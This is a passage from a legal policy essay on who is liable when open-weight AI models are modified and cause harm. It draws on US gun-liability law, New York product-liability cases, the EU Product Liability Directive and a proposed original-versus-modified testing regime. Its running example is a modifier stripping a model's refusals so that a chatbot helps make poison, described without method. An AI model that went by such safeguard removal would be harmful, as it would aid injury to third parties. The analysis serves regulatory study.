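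People often fine-tune models, and most of the resulting models are similar, so Kaplow's argument supports a clear rule for them. Major retraining of the most capable models is much rarer and more varied, which makes a standard more attractive. But a standard that a court applies only after release would do little good if the model were dangerous. A modifier should therefore be able to ask the regulator for a binding decision before publishing the weights, much as an American gun maker can ask ATF to classify a product before selling it. The regulator could judge each unusual model on its facts, and the modifier would know its duties before release.

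## Who is liable when a modified product does harm

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test even if nobody gets hurt. A court decides liability for harm after an injured person sues. A modifier far below every compute threshold may still owe damages, as may a developer that filed all its paperwork.

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that refuses to help make poisons. An anonymous modifier removes the refusals and uploads the result to a hosting site. A start-up builds a chatbot on it, and a customer uses the chatbot to make a poison that injures his neighbour. The customer is liable but probably can't pay. The neighbour will therefore consider suing the original developer, the modifier, the hosting site and the start-up.

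### The federal shield for gun makers

Federal law would have stopped most claims against the weapon's maker if the weapon had been a gun. Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in 2005, after cities began suing gun companies over street crime. The act bars civil suits against licensed manufacturers and sellers "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, ammunition or a component.

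The Act has six exceptions. Four cover sellers convicted of certain illegal transfers, negligent sellers (for instance, those who supply a gun to someone obviously dangerous), broken contracts, and enforcement by the US attorney general. The other two matter more for convertible guns.

One exception allows suits over defects in a gun's design or manufacture. But if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury, so this exception excludes nearly every shooting victim. The other, called the predicate exception, applies when a company knowingly broke a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to assign responsibility.

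Mexico tried to use the predicate exception against seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, arguing that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a trial judge dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every criminal misuse of her goods just by knowing that some will occur. To aid a crime, a company must take part in it and want it to succeed, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that plaintiffs with better evidence can still use the predicate exception.

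By that standard, a developer who releases weights knowing that some people will remove the model's safeguards and misuse it is not an accomplice to their crimes. A modifier might be an accomplice if they post the model without its safeguards on a criminal forum and help buyers use it.

### The suits against Glock

Chicago, Baltimore, Seattle, Minnesota and New Jersey have sued Glock over pistols that people convert into machine guns, according to *Judge Allows New Jersey's Lawsuit Against Major Gun Maker to Continue* (2025), an article in the pro-gun outlet Bearing Arms. The weakness at issue also led California to pass AB 1127, but the suits seek to hold Glock responsible for it.

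New Jersey alleges that Glock knew its design was easy to convert but ignored requests from police and officials to change it, although the company had shown in Europe that it could. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Lisa Adubato let the case continue. She thought these allegations went beyond Mexico's because they concerned Glock's own deliberate choices and named specific statutes, including a New Jersey law requiring gun companies to use reasonable controls and the state's general product liability law.

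The judge's use of the product liability law is open to challenge. PLCAA's exception for defects treats a criminal shooting as the sole legal cause of the harm. That limit has little effect if a plaintiff can bring the same defect claim under the predicate exception. PLCAA also requires courts to read the exceptions so that they do not conflict, so an appeals court could well disagree with her. At this stage, she had to accept the state's allegations as true.

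The other rulings are just as preliminary. In Chicago, Judge Allen Walker rejected Glock's PLCAA defence in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Glock must face city of Chicago lawsuit* (2025). Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026) reports that he again refused to let Glock appeal early in April 2026. A Minnesota court refused to dismiss that state's case in August 2025. Minnesota added claims in April 2026 that new Glock models can still be converted, according to *Minnesota v. Glock*, a timeline by Giffords, the state's co-counsel.

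Congress could end these cases. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would change PLCAA's definitions and require courts to dismiss any barred suit already under way.

AI developers have no such federal immunity. If Congress copied PLCAA for them, the poisoned neighbour would probably have no claim against the original developer, because the customer's crime would count as the sole cause. But PLCAA protects only manufacturers with a federal licence. An AI version could protect only developers that had passed a worst-case safety test. This would give developers a strong reason to run the test and would leave anonymous modifiers unprotected.

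### When someone else removed the safety guard

Without an immunity statute, the neighbour's case would depend on ordinary state law. Product liability law makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof that they were careless. Traditionally, it applies only if the product reached the user without substantial change, so a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone else altered it.

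New York has some of the clearest cases on removed safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The state's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a manufacturer must sell a safe machine but need not make its safety features impossible to bypass, even if it could foresee that a customer would try.

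The precedent strongly favours open-weight developers, but New York has limited it in two ways. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. A plaintiff could compare that forklift to a model released under a licence that invites people to modify it. The developer would reply that it had invited fine-tuning in general and had never meant the model to run without refusals. That reply is reasonable, but weaker if the developer also publishes a version with no refusal training.

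The second limit is the duty to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. The court held that the manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn users of the danger of using the grinder without the guard. A warning would not stop a poisoner, but it could help the hospital from earlier sections, which might accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. A developer that knows about this risk but omits it from the model's documentation would have a weak defense if a patient were hurt.

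Other states are stricter with manufacturers. In New Jersey, a manufacturer can still be liable for misuse that was "objectively foreseeable", a rule the court applied to Glock in Adubato. An Ohio court held in 1995 that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. Removing a model's refusals is a highly foreseeable misuse, since OpenAI did it to gpt-oss before release to test the effects.

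Even in those states, the neighbour would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the harm. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate, and in *Deep Ignorance* it added less than 1 percent to the computing required. The developer could answer that a modifier can put the missing knowledge back for very little money. That answer is less persuasive if, as here, the modifier only removed refusals and added no knowledge.

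### Models as components

The start-up's chatbot contains someone else's model, so the model's developer might also rely on the rule for component makers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, the supplier of a sound component is not liable just because another company builds it into a dangerous product. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

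A developer that posts weights online and has no contact with the start-up has not participated in making the chatbot, but one whose engineers helped adapt the model for it might have. The rule therefore discourages developers from helping the businesses that use their models, even when the help would make the products safer. It also leaves open whether a model with easily removed refusals is a sound component, which is essentially the same question raised earlier.

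A federal judge in Florida applied the component rule to AI in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot he had used heavily. She also sued Google, which she alleged had helped integrate the underlying language model into the service. Judge Anne Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer to proceed, and let the mother argue that the app was a product with respect to its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

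Courts have often refused to treat information as a product, which is a further difficulty for the neighbour, but that ruling would help. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A developer would compare its model's answer about poisons to a passage in that book, while the neighbour would say the flaw was in how the company built the model.

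The start-up is the easiest defendant to reach under these rules, because it sold the finished chatbot and could have tested it. The modifier might also be liable for negligence, but a plaintiff would have to find him first. The hosting site would rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most claims that treat them as the publisher of what users upload. Whether that protection covers model weights is unsettled. The site would have a stronger argument if it only stored the file than if it also ran the model and generated the answers.

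### Bills on AI liability

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that somebody else was at fault, and the law doesn't determine how much each party should pay. SB 1047's duty of care over derivatives might have made that easier to decide, but it never took effect.

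Two bills in the U.S. Senate take opposing approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deployed a system would be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the system. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

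### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's product liability law now explicitly covers software. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The Directive applies to products first placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May from December 9. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, so the original model remains under the old rules.

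Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. If someone used a model stripped of its safeguards to break into a company's network, the company would have to rely on other law, as would a person defamed by a chatbot's output.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it to commercial use, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets a threshold for a "substantial" modification, the Directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature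 of the hazard or increases the risk.

The condition about foresight could help a company that removes an open-weight model's refusals and sells the result. A careful developer will predict in its risk assessment that people will remove the refusals. The company could then argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial, so the company is not the manufacturer of the modified model. This argument becomes stronger as the developer's assessment improves. A court might avoid this outcome by reading the condition narrowly, but it would be safer for legislators to say that predicting a dangerous change does not excuse the person who makes it.

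The requirement that the change be outside the manufacturer's control is also awkward for open-weight models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and most open-weight licences allow people to modify the model. Read literally, this would make the original developer liable for all its licensees' modifications, which goes too far when the developer never sees the modified versions. Under one of the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component just by making it technically possible, but an express licence is more than that. Developers may respond by forbidding the removal of safeguards in their licences. This would do little to stop anonymous modifiers, but it might shift liability away from the developers.

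Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if its author developed or supplied it "outside the course of a commercial activity". Giving a product away can still be commercial, so a company that releases weights to attract customers would struggle to claim the exemption. The table shows how the Directive applies to the four defendants in the poisoning example, assuming that all the products are new enough to be covered.

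| Defendant | Likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Covered if the release was commercial, but not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after release |
| Anonymous modifier | Exempt if the work was a hobby and the model is free and open-source, but possibly a manufacturer if he sells it |
| Hosting site | At risk only if it counts as a distributor and cannot name a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month of a request |
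| Start-up | Liable as the chatbot's manufacturer, including for a defective model inside it |

If the hobbyist's model is exempt, the hosting site has no liability for it under the Directive either. The start-up cannot use that exemption for its own commercial product.

The original developer would argue that the model was safe when released and the modifier made it dangerous. The neighbour would argue that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove. The Directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which helps the neighbour. It also does not reduce a defendant's liability because a third party contributed to the harm, so the manufacturer of a defective product may have to pay in full even if a criminal also caused the injury. American gun law, by contrast, treats the criminal's act as the only cause.

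Licence terms that disclaim all liability do not bind the injured person. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company that ignored its regulatory duties could therefore find it harder to defend a claim, although it is debatable whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as product safety requirements.

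EU countries have to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law-firm survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Where a country has not passed a law, an injured person generally can't use the Directive directly against a private company, though national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

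### Testing the original against the modified model

Working out which company caused a defect may be harder than applying the definitions. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a paper in the University of Oxford's repository, Hacker and Holweg propose comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier would be liable. If it does, the original developer would be liable. If both contributed, for example because the modifier made an existing fault worse, the injured person could claim the full amount from either.

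One example is a chatbot that a company adapts to decide who qualifies for car insurance. If the adapted chatbot discriminates but the original model does not, the problem must have come from the company's fine-tuning data.

The comparison needs many runs to catch a rare fault. If a tester runs the original *n* times and sees no harmful output, then with 95 percent confidence:

highest remaining failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

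Even if a model completes a thousand test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. An injured person could not afford much testing of this kind, so it matters who has to pay for it.

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the companies share the work of testing before anyone is hurt. The original developer would run standard tests on the base model and publish the results. The modifier would repeat those tests on the modified model, analyse any differences and test it for its intended use. They also propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, a court would presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. Depositing a model would be easy for open-weight developers, who have already published it and only need to make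 sure someone keeps the exact version.

They would also treat a modifier as the manufacturer whenever it becomes a new provider under the AI Act. They think this should happen when a change significantly raises the risk, even if it took little compute, and that removing refusals by altering the weights would normally qualify. Using one definition for both laws would be simpler. But the Commission's guidelines use the one-third compute threshold as their main indicator of a new provider, so for now most people who remove refusals from models would probably be neither providers nor manufacturers.

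The comparison works well for faults that fine-tuning introduces, such as the biased insurance data, but badly for removed refusals. The original model refuses to explain how to make a poison and the stripped one explains it, so under this test only the modifier would be at fault, even if the original developer had released a model that contained the knowledge and had a safeguard anyone could easily remove. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, but their comparison does not measure that failure. A better test would add a third model, the original with its refusals removed by a competent tester. If that version gives the same dangerous help as the modifier's, the ability came from the original developer.

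### Who should bear the cost

The economic argument for holding the original developer liable is that it can often prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Hacker and Holweg make this argument about regulatory duties, reasoning that one company can act at the source instead of a thousand companies downstream. The developer can filter data, test the worst case and decide whether to release the weights at all. It is also easier to find than most modifiers and more likely to have money or insurance.

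A gun company can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of each pistol, but a developer that gives weights away has no price to raise and earns nothing from a hospital that benefits from them. If the developer had to pay for every harm caused by any modified version, it might stop releasing weights even when the public benefits were much greater than the harm. This argument is weaker for companies that use open releases to sell hosted versions of the same model, but strong for universities and non-profit laboratories.

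Holding the modifier liable seems fairer, since the modifier chose to make the change and may be the only person who knew about it. It also encourages businesses to test what they build. But many modifiers are anonymous, abroad or poor. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it.

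Suppose a modifier has $20,000, and his model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but he expects to lose only $200 because he can't lose more than he has. A $5,000 precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $50,000 but save him only $100, so he has no financial reason to take it. He has even less reason if nobody can identify him, because he then expects to lose nothing.

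The victim is best protected when the developer and the modifier are each liable for the full amount, as they are in the EU when both are responsible for the same damage. The victim can then collect everything from the developer, who can try to recover a share from the modifier. If the modifier has vanished, the developer bears the modifier's share too. That is reasonable if the modifier only exposed an ability that the developer had released, but much less so if the modifier added one that the developer had deliberately left out. In that case the modifier should pay, along with any business that sold the modified model without adequate testing.

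Some victims would then get nothing, because the modifier who added the ability is untraceable and no business was involved. Hosting sites could reduce the number of such cases by verifying the identity of people who upload modified versions of the most capable models, though anyone determined to stay anonymous could still use BitTorrent. The Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone, preferably without public money. A levy on large developers could fund a scheme and spread the cost across the industry, but it would have to charge careful developers less than careless ones to give them a reason to take more care. Even a well-funded scheme could not cover a pandemic, which would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so for harm on that scale the rules that apply before release matter far more than the right to sue afterwards.
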